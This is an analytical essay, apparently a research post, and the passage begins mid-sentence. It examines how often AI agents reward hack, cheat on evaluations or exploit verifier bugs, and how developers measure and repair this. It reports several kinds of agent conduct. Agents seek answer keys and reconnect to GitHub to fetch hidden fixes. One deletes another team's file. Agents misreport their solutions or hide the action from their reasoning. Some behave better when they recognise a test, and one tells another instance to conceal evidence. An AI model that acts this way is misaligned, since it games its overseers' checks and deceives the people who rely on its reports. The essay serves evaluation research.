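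W can be small even for a strong model. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and looked for the encrypted answers. Anthropic documented 18 attempts to recover the answer key, of which 2 succeeded, so counting only successes would have missed the other 16.

### Why ability can produce sudden shifts

Stronger models should find more flaws, and the increase can be sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents in simulated settings such as traffic control, with rewards that differed from the real goal. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size or training length. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward while doing worse at the real goal. In some cases, performance on the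 real goal dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. In one traffic simulation, larger networks learned to stop cars from merging onto a highway, because the reward measured average speed and the waiting cars did little to lower it.

Those rewards were badly chosen metrics, but a bug in a checker can produce the same pattern if it takes several steps to exploit. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability s. The chance of completing all ten is s¹⁰, which is 0.1% for s = 50%, 11% for s = 80% and 60% for s = 95%. A new kind of cheating would therefore seem to appear suddenly, even if the model's reliability at single steps had improved steadily.

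*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* similarly predicts that difficult hacks will become more frequent once models cross the thresholds needed to carry them out. It doesn't address how further capability affects the rate after that. In the three-factor formula, F can't exceed one, so once a model reliably finds a flaw, greater ability can raise the rate only by making the exploit work more often, and any other change in the rate must come from willingness.

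This affects how well a test result predicts cheating on other tasks. Most frontier models can find an easy shortcut, such as searching the web for an answer, so a test built on easy shortcuts mostly measures C, the share of discovered flaws that a model uses. Suppose C is 4%, and the model's chance of finding a subtle bug in a proof checker rises from 1% to 50%. Its cheating rate on the easy test stays at 4%, but the rate at which it tries to exploit the subtle bug rises from 0.04% to 2%.

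### Training can raise or lower willingness

Two models built on the same base give the clearest evidence that training affects cheating rates. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) gives agents multi-step work with tools, such as processing data, reconstructing files and making programs faster. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% on the same tasks for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had far more reinforcement learning.

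The comparison doesn't isolate willingness to cheat, though. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero a much better reasoner, so it may also have found more of the flaws. According to DeepSeek's technical reports, R1-Zero also went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, while V3 first learned from example answers and then had some reinforcement learning. Some of the gap could come from V3's training in good behaviour, which R1-Zero never had.

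A low cheating rate on standard tasks also doesn't prove that a model is unwilling to cheat. Rogero reports, as a key finding of Thaman's benchmark, that models which don't hack on the standard tasks may do so on harder variants. A model that quickly finds an honest solution has little reason to cheat, so easy tasks can hide its willingness to do so. Making the environments harder to exploit reduced hacking, but this works through F and W and doesn't necessarily change what a model would do if it found another flaw.

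Training can also make a model more responsive to whatever is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research fine-tuned versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then examined what the model did when the two conflicted. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favored the grader, and this preference grew as its training progressed.

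A preference for satisfying the grader can raise or lower the cheating rate. A model with this preference will tend to use an exploit that the grader accepts, but it has a reason to behave well if it predicts that an evaluator is looking for cheating and will penalize it. Safety training that penalizes detected cheating could therefore lower C in general, or only where the model expects someone to notice.

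Asking a model not to cheat did little to stop it in 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task, even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. In one test, the model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. These percentages are all multiples of five, so there may have been only 20 runs per prompt. In that case, each has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and the differences between prompts could easily be due to chance, though the high rate under every prompt is much less likely to be.

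### The measurements side by side

Two larger comparisons of frontier models appeared in the second half of 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models on cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. A language model checked the record of each run for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated while doing ordinary tasks for users.

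The table puts these beside the other main measurements.

| Measurement | Task | What counted as cheating | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, spring 2025 | Software and AI research tasks | Any attempt at reward hacking | All attempts by o3 on two task sets | 1% to 2% |
| METR, June 2025 | One task | Reward hacking | Five prompts, perhaps 20 runs each | 70% to 95% |
| Thaman, May 2026 | Multi-step work with tools | Exploiting the task's shortcuts | Two related DeepSeek models | 0.6% and 13.9% |
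| Cursor, June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark | Retrieving a known solution | 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% of successful runs |
| METR, June 2026 | Long software tasks | Exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's highest for a public model on the same agent software |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Attempts at prohibited or out-of-scope actions | About 475 runs for each of five models | 7.8% to 14.1% |
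| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Ordinary agent tasks | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 25 scenarios, 20 models | 0.8% to 62.8% |

METR did not report a cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its estimates of the task length the model can handle suggest that cheating was common on the tasks that affected them most. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), but left no data for several of the longest informative tasks. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

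### What AISI's sample can distinguish

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's five percentages, and a count of 67 out of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The other four percentages also match whole numbers of runs out of 475, so all five models probably had the same number. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin on a rate p from n runs is about

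1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For GPT-5.4, p is 0.141 and n is 475, which gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points.

| Model | Runs with detected cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0% to 17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6% to 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5% to 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5% to 11.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.4% to 10.2% |

The largest difference, between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, is 6.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two other pairs, GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos Preview, also differ by more than their margins. But five models make ten pairs, and only the largest difference remains significant after correcting for ten comparisons. When the models are pooled by developer, the cheating rate is 12.7% for OpenAI and 8.4% for Anthropic. Chance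 alone would rarely produce this gap, but the idea of pooling them this way came from looking at the results.

These margins would be wider if the runs included repeated attempts at the same task. For example, if the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at a task, every margin would be about 1.5 times as large. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would then barely exceed its margin. If all the models attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task could recover some of the lost precision.

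AISI found no clear trend of cheating with capability, and concluded that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, must matter a great deal. The three GPT models also showed no clear trend, with rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% over successive versions. The rate fell 1.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the margin of error is 4.3 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of nearly 3. The data therefore rule out a large trend across these three versions but not a modest one. To detect a rise from 12% to 15% reliably, AISI would need about 2,000 runs of each model.

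Missed cases add an error that more runs wouldn't reduce. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitoring model misses some cheating. If two models both cheated in 13% of runs, and the monitor caught 90% of one model's cases but only 60% of the other's, the reported rates would be 11.7% and 7.8%. That 3.9-point gap is about as large as most gaps in the table. AISI tested the monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand, but a monitor's miss rate can differ between models.

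### A wider spread in December

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports more of Gray Swan's results. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

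The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, a model would have 125 runs, and one cheat would give a rate of 0.8%. Some scenarios must have more variants, because Gray Swan gives GPT-6.2 Sol a rate of 1.1%, which isn't a multiple of 0.8%. Still, the lowest rates seem to be based on very few cheats. One cheat in 125 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4%, and Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The test therefore can't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Opus 5.5, though it does show that both cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

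Gray Swan's figures also include two comparisons between generations on the same test, and in both the newer models cheated less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if cheating simply rose with capability. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's rate fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models. The Google comparison may mix size with generation, because "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, faster models.

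### Why the figures don't form a scaling curve

A scaling curve requires one test, one definition of cheating and a range of models that differ mainly in capability. The measurements in the table meet none of these conditions, so the apparent trend depends on which rows are compared. Comparing o3's 1% to 2% in 2025 with AISI's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests a steep rise, but comparing METR's 80% in 2025 with Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests a hundredfold fall.

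The same model ranks differently on different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model on its agent software, but AISI couldn't distinguish it from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect the rate. Access to the scoring code also matters. o3 could read the function that timed its program, whereas an agent looking for a flag only has to submit the right string and may have no scoring code to read.

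Results also conflict among studies that each compared several models on a single test. Hacking generally rose with capability in ImpossibleBench and Cursor's audit but fell in SpecBench. The three tests depend on the factors in different ways, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

No model can pass ImpossibleBench's contradictory tasks honestly, but programming skill helps a model write a workaround, so the cheating rate can rise with capability unless training has made the model less willing to cheat. In Cursor's audit, agents cheated by retrieving published solutions, which stronger agents are usually better at finding. SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden test scores came mostly from honest mistakes, which stronger models make less often, so the gap can shrink even if models remain just as willing to cheat.

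Claude models in ImpossibleBench and GPT models in Cursor's audit are exceptions to the rising trends. That the exceptions come from a different developer on each test suggests that capability alone doesn't determine the cheating rate. Developers train on different tasks, with different checkers and different penalties for cheating, which could make their models prone to different kinds of shortcut.

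The table has a more basic limitation as evidence about checker exploits, because much of what it counts, like the copied solutions in Cursor's audit, is forbidden behaviour that a flawless checker would also accept. An agent that finds a flag by attacking the wrong machine still submits the correct flag. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache did free it, but by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to reveal METR's hidden tests did exploit flaws in the evaluation software, but a program written with information from those tests might still work perfectly well.

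None of the large comparisons reports checker exploits separately for each model. An overall cheating rate of 12% could include 10 percentage points of checker exploits or almost none, and the difference would matter greatly to a developer about to train against a flawed test suite.

### Less cheating or less visible cheating

Cheating rates in late 2026 may be low because newer models have become less willing to cheat, or because they cheat in ways and places that the tests miss. The observed rate is the true rate times the share of cheating that the evaluator detects, so a fall in either would look the same.

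If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cheated at the same true rate, Gray Swan's detection rate would have had to fall to 29% of its previous level to produce the measured drop from 14.1% to 4.1%. For Gemini, the drop from 62.8% to 8.0% would require detection to fall to 13% of its previous level. Better hiding alone seems unlikely to explain changes that large, because the scenarios are fixed and the evaluators know which shortcuts to watch for. A more serious possibility is that a model recognises the scenario as a test, because it could then behave well there without hiding anything.

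peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure this directly. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut placed there to see whether the model takes it. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, told it was a benchmark |
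|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but it lowered Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. A developer who tested the two models only with the extra line might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, even though Fable 5.2 still cheated 34% of the time with the original prompt.

That second fall could mean that Fable 5.2 had become less willing to cheat, or that it sometimes recognised the honeypot without the extra line. The result comes from one environment and one added sentence, and peralice calls the work very tentative. A model might also read the extra line as a hint about what the user wants. Cheating less would then be a reasonable response to an instruction and not evidence of calculated good behaviour.

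The same post also gives reasons to find the low rates less reassuring. On a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in almost every environment and about 10% on average. The next lowest model, Opus 5.5, averaged about 30%. (The two models tied in Gray Swan's test.) peralice at first thought some of the grader's flags were false alarms, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. The descriptions turned out to be false, and a reviewer who relied on them would have recorded no cheating. The numbers Fable 5.2 reported differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did.

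AISI ran into the same difficulty with earlier models. When AISI asked about runs with detected cheating, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87%. These figures cover only detected cases, in which the models were caught through their actions. Cheating that looks like ordinary work, such as tuning a program to a test's specific inputs, would be harder to recognise that way.

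Evaluators can remove most of the doubt about missed cases by planting shortcuts and using software to detect when a model takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of command-line tasks, so the evaluation doesn't depend on a person or a language model noticing the hack. Detection is nearly certain for planted shortcuts, but if newer models can recognise them, these are the flaws that a test-aware model is most likely to leave alone. The method also can't count exploits that nobody planted.

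Naturally occurring flaws are a better test of what a model would do to a real checker. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from TerminalBench 4.0 that asks for a faster version of a graph-matching routine. The task's scoring has known flaws, and peralice raised the target score so that it would be hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the function that the benchmark timed and tailored its optimizations to the evaluation data. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement applies mainly to shortcuts that are easy to recognize as shortcuts.

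Records of real use avoid the problem of test awareness, but studies of them have focused on other behaviour. Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which the research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of people working with coding agents for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Transluce found high rates of both, and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts in one collection to be flagrant or highly consequential. These transcripts predate the models with the lowest cheating rates, and lying about a result is different from exploiting a checker, so they can't show which explanation is right.

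METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models showed far less cheating, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. One reason for this concern was an incident OpenAI had reported, in which a model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

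On this view, a low rate alone can't show that a model has become more honest. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the extra line, so some of the improvement may be real. But the further fall to 7% shows that a rate measured in an obvious test can greatly understate the rate elsewhere. peralice's comparison covered only the two Claude models, so it is unknown whether the same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%.

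## What happens when the checker is repaired

Developers repair a checker when they notice an exploit, often in the middle of a search, so it is usually wrong to assume that the checker does not change. If repairs remove the most easily found flaws first, each further exploit should take more search to find than the last. But if a search that loses one exploit soon finds another, the exploit rate should recover after every repair.

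### Fixing the common flaws first

Models of software reliability growth describe how often a program fails while its developers test it and fix each fault they find. They apply to checkers too. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single output triggers flaw i, and suppose the developer notices and fixes each flaw the first time an output triggers it. The flaw survives t outputs with probability of about e^(−pᵢt), so the expected exploit rate after t outputs is

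F(t) = Σ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt)

If every flaw is equally rare, the rate of exploit discovery falls exponentially as the checker is repaired. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, studied software that developers keep revising and found a much slower decline, roughly in inverse proportion to testing time.

The decline is slow because the flaws differ in rarity. After t outputs, the developer has probably fixed the flaws much more common than 1 in t, while much rarer ones hardly affect the rate. Most of what remains comes from flaws with a rate near 1/t, and no single flaw can contribute more than about 0.37/t. With c flaws for every factor of e in rarity, the even spread behind the logarithmic fuzzing law, the sum becomes

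F(t) ≈ c ∫ e^(−pt) dp ≈ c/t

The table compares two imaginary checkers that start with the same exploit rate. One has five flaws, with rates falling in tenfold steps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. The other has 111 flaws, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Outputs tested so far | Exploit rate, five flaws of mixed rarity | Exploit rate, 111 equally rare flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 900 |
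| 1,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 910 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 20 million |

With mixed flaws, cutting the exploit rate tenfold takes ten times as much testing. Each repair makes the next exploit harder to find, as the optimistic prediction says, but a new search as large as all the testing so far would still find about 0.47 exploits on average.

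The formula also assumes that the developer notices every exploit. In reinforcement learning, an unnoticed exploit earns a reward and leads to no repair. If the developer notices only one exploit in ten, the rate after t outputs is about c/(0.1t), so it takes ten times as many outputs to fall to the same level.

### A repair that held

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that seems to have worked on the first attempt. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents do tasks on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. Details like an email's ID must match exactly, while a judge model compares free text.

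The team used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the only action to compare was the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex strings of code, and the judge accepted messages that contained no answer. The team then added a second judgement, about the message's style, which was the same for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

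The style check may have worked so well because it covered a whole family of exploits. Any message that confuses the judge with code also looks wrong as a message to a user. However, Froger and colleagues don't report exploit rates or the length of the follow-up runs, so a rarer exploit could have gone unnoticed.

Ordinary tests can easily miss an exploit like this one. On 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, but the runs came from agents doing the benchmark, not from a model trained against the verifier. The team also tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference solutions and warns that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated.

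### Blocked commands and new ones

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest example of a model finding new exploits after a repair. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a coding model trained with reinforcement learning to fix bugs in real software projects. A project's version history can contain the official fix, so the model's developers removed the branches, tags and links to remote copies that could reveal it. Later in training, the model found many new ways to get the fix, including reconnecting the project to GitHub, the site that hosts it, and downloading the history with "git clone" or "curl".

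The developers blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent why. They kept network access on because agents also need it for legitimate work such as installing packages. After inspecting runs by hand, they reported that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking.

The report also plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, against training steps, and the curves with and without the blocker differ. It attributes the unblocked result to agents learning to retrieve the fixes as they became more capable. With the blocker, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which the report describes as a new ability to work on long tasks.

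These curves show benchmark scores, not the share of solutions that agents retrieved, so they can't give an exploit rate. They also don't show how long a repair delayed the next exploit, which a forecast would need. The report doesn't give the number of runs the developers inspected. An agent could also get the fix by installing a newer release of the project, using a command with no repository link, although the report describes no agent doing this.

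All these exploits used leaked answers, which may be unusually easy to replace when one leak is closed, because an agent needs only one copy of the answer and there can be many. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on similar tasks, models recovered the reference code from the version history, leftover build files and a parallel source directory. The team had to remove all of these, along with installed copies of the projects. An agent that exploits a flaw in the checker itself may have no such substitute once the flaw is repaired.

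Both predictions can hold for the same checker at different times. Suppose a model has three possible exploits, with exposures of 3, 2 and 0.02 rewarded exploits per step, and onset comes near step 280 divided by the exposure, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Blocking the most exposed exploit moves onset only from about step 93 to step 140. Blocking the next one as well moves it to step 14,000. A developer would therefore think that repairs were useless after the first one and that the problem was solved after the second. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a single pattern, exploitation did recover quickly, with three of four models taking up another pattern by step 80.

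Blocking an exploit from the start of training can also keep a model from becoming good at it. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked attempts to retrieve fixes throughout fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model's score fell slightly when the restriction was later removed. The paper suggests that the model had never practised this kind of retrieval, so its attempts worked less well than ordinary problem-solving. The fall could also be noise, but the explanation fits the exposure account, because a blocked exploit earns no reward.

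### Repairs that add a flaw

A repair adds new code, which can contain mistakes. If each repair has a 20% chance of adding a flaw, fixing ten original flaws and all the flaws added along the way takes 12.5 repairs on average.

The risk that a repair adds a new flaw matters most late in testing, when the remaining flaws are rare. Suppose a developer fixes a flaw that 1 output in a million triggers, but the fix has a 1% chance of adding one that 1 output in 1,000 triggers. The fix removes an exploit rate of 0.000001 and adds an expected rate of 0.00001, which is ten times as high. The repair therefore makes the checker worse on average unless the developer tests the new version thoroughly. Testing only the original exploit wouldn't reveal the new flaw.

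### A small kernel and the tools around it

Designers can also try to build a checker with very few flaws from the start. In Lean, a person or model usually writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Lean's front end runs the tactics and builds a proof term, which records the argument in Lean's logic. A small program called the kernel then checks that this term proves the stated theorem. If a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it, so reviewers can concentrate on the kernel instead of on hundreds of tactics.

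The kernel cannot check whether the stated theorem is the intended one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks. They confirmed 398 defects by machine, including theorems with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions, though some versions contain the same problems. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a model can pass only by exploiting the checker. Exploits therefore have the largest advantage when the training set contains false theorems.

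Some tactics also make a proof depend on more of Lean being correct. For example, "native_decide" runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the whole compiler must be correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in this machinery have produced proofs of false statements, and recommend that benchmarks ban or restrict the tactic.

### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from a Lean bug

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported a surprising result on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The larger of its two models, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of 658 problems, but the smaller model, with 7 billion, solved 13 that the larger one had not. The paper presented this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and noted that the smaller model often used functions for converting between infinite and finite sizes, which the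 larger one did not.

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) found the problem within about a day. Both of the small model's example proofs in the paper used "apply?", a command that searches for useful lemmas. If the search fails, "apply?" fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean should warn that the proof is incomplete. The size functions could cause a mismatch between the levels that Lean assigns to types. But in Lean 4.9.0, this mismatch combined with "apply?" stopped the front end before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel, so the proof seemed to pass.

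The "skill" was therefore at least partly a way to trigger the bug. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reports that two of the known affected proofs were the small model's PutnamBench solutions and one came from another benchmark, MiniF2F. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model, but not the large one, had learned the exploit.

The model had many chances to learn the exploit during training. Each iteration of reinforcement learning produced 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 proofs, and rewarded those that passed. If 1 attempt in 10,000 had used the exploit successfully, it would have earned about 0.8 rewards per iteration. Ren and colleagues believed the proofs were genuine, so they had no reason to count such rewards.

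When the small model wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, its PutnamBench total rose from 11 with 32 attempts per problem to 23 with 1,024. When it reasoned first, the total rose only from 9 to 11. A rare exploit that works on otherwise unsolvable problems would produce this pattern, but two confirmed cases are too few to explain 12 extra solutions.

According to *Prover Agent* (2025), a second version of the DeepSeek paper corrected for the bug. Lean's own fix protects only people who install it. More than a year later, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) found another apparent proof by the same small model that used "apply?" under Lean 4.9.0. This proof passed the Kimina Lean Server's placeholder scan, although the server had flagged one of the original example proofs as incomplete. An audit of the proof's assumptions revealed the gap.

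### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a function linked to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for people to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.) The checks covered each known kind of failure separately.

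| What could have gone wrong | How the checks covered it |
|---|---|
| Mathlib states the hypothesis incorrectly | Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed the definition |
| The proof establishes a different theorem | Two tools compared its theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's statement |
| The proof contains a placeholder or an added assumption | An audit found only Lean's three standard axioms |
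| One kernel has a bug | Several separately written checkers accepted the proof |
| Lean's logic itself is inconsistent | Two checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof |
| Code in the proof files interferes with the checker | The checkers read an exported copy that contained no code to run |

Comparing the theorem with a separate statement also guards against the DeepSeek failure, because a theorem that never entered Lean's records would be missing from the export.

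*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks. Lean's own kernel accepted all 175,187 files. Nanoda, an independent checker, took 28 minutes to accept the exported proof of about 62 gigabytes. Another independent checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. This failure was safe because the checkers didn't accept a proof they couldn't fully check.

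### When a second checker multiplies the difficulty

As in the fuzzing example, two independent flaws that each appear once in a million outputs appear together once in a trillion. But if 1 in 100 of the outputs that fool the first checker also fool the second, this overlap matters far more than the two separate rates, because it raises the joint rate 10,000 times, to 1 in 100 million.

Developers can't measure a very small overlap by testing. At a joint rate of one in a trillion, they would need about a trillion outputs to see one double failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made this objection to safety systems that run several separately written programs. They argued that at very high reliability, experiments can't justify the assumption that the programs fail independently, and that the other arguments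 for this assumption are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

*The reward must also depend on both checkers accepting the same output.* If fooling one checker earns half the reward, a search that builds on partial success, such as an evolutionary search, can find the two exploits one at a time. At the rates above, this takes about two million attempts instead of a trillion, provided one output can combine both exploits. Averaging the two checkers' scores can therefore lose most of the protection gained by requiring both to accept.

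Some parts of Lean are hard for anyone to implement, so programmers working separately can easily make mistakes in the same place. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) gives the example of the complicated bookkeeping for nested inductive types, which are data types defined partly in terms of themselves. Breitner, who created con-leche, recalls that very few serious bugs surfaced for years, until powerful AI models produced a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and other checkers in 2026. The low failure rate under earlier testing therefore didn't hold under a stronger searcher.

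Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited one without being asked, but it did so through the front end. Reinforcement learning can also make an exploit more common without any plan to cheat.

Con-leche avoids the problem of shared coding mistakes with a correctness proof that covers both the checking program and the logic it implements, so its protection doesn't depend on having different bugs from Lean's kernel. The proof relies on set theory being consistent.

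Additional kernels can all miss a failure that occurs before the proof reaches them. Rute notes that lean4checker, which runs finished proofs through the kernel again, would not have caught the DeepSeek bug on its own because the false theorem never entered the records it reads. A misleading definition does reach every kernel, but it passes because it is valid Lean. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small demonstration files, some of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the three files that relied on misleading definitions or types, and only someone who read the definitions could see what those files had proved.

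## Estimating the risk before a large run

Before paying for a large search, developers can test a checker with a small pilot, such as a few thousand outputs from the starting model or a short stretch of training. Several methods exist for forecasting a much larger run from such a pilot. Most come from statistics and software testing, and researchers have tried only some of them on reward hacking.

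### When the pilot finds nothing

Suppose a pilot of n independent outputs contains no exploits. If the exploit rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on the rate:

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 outputs before training to measure how often a model produced each judge-fooling pattern. A pattern absent from all 4,000 could still have a rate of up to 0.075%. Each training run had 76,800 outputs, so at that rate the pattern could appear about 58 times in one run, even if training did not make it more common.

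After a pilot that turns up no exploits, a run K times as large could still contain up to 3K exploits on average. To bring that number down to one, the pilot would have to be three times as large as the run itself. The true rate may be zero, but a pilot without exploits can't show that.

Whether 58 exploits matter depends on how quickly training reinforces them. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, every pattern that reached onset was common enough to produce about 30 accepted exploits in 4,000 outputs, so their pilot was very unlikely to miss one. The LeetCode loophole was much rarer, at 0.09% of outputs, and still took over within about 100 steps. A pilot of 4,000 outputs would miss it about 3% of the time, and would miss a loophole half as common about 17% of the time.

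The bound also assumes that the outputs are independent draws from all the tasks in the run. Lyu and colleagues took 16 outputs on each of 250 problems. If a flaw affects only 1% of problems, there is an 8% chance that none of the 250 has it, and taking more outputs on the same problems wouldn't reduce that chance.

### Flaws that turn up only once

If the pilot does find exploits, the rare ones give a clue to what it missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next output triggers a flaw not yet seen is

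f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of flaws seen exactly once. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented such estimators, and the chapter introduces them through their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

If flaw i has rate pᵢ and each output triggers at most one flaw, then after n outputs the chance that the next one triggers an unseen flaw is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected number of flaws seen exactly once is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives nearly the same sum, so the number of flaws seen exactly once, divided by n, estimates the chance that the next output triggers an unseen flaw.

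Suppose a pilot of 10,000 outputs reveals seven flaws, three of them only once. The estimated chance that a new output triggers an unseen flaw is then 3/10,000, or 0.03%. In a run of a million outputs from the same model, about 300 would trigger flaws that didn't appear in the pilot. Those 300 could all come from one flaw or from dozens. Because the estimate rests on only three flaws, it could easily be off by a factor of three.

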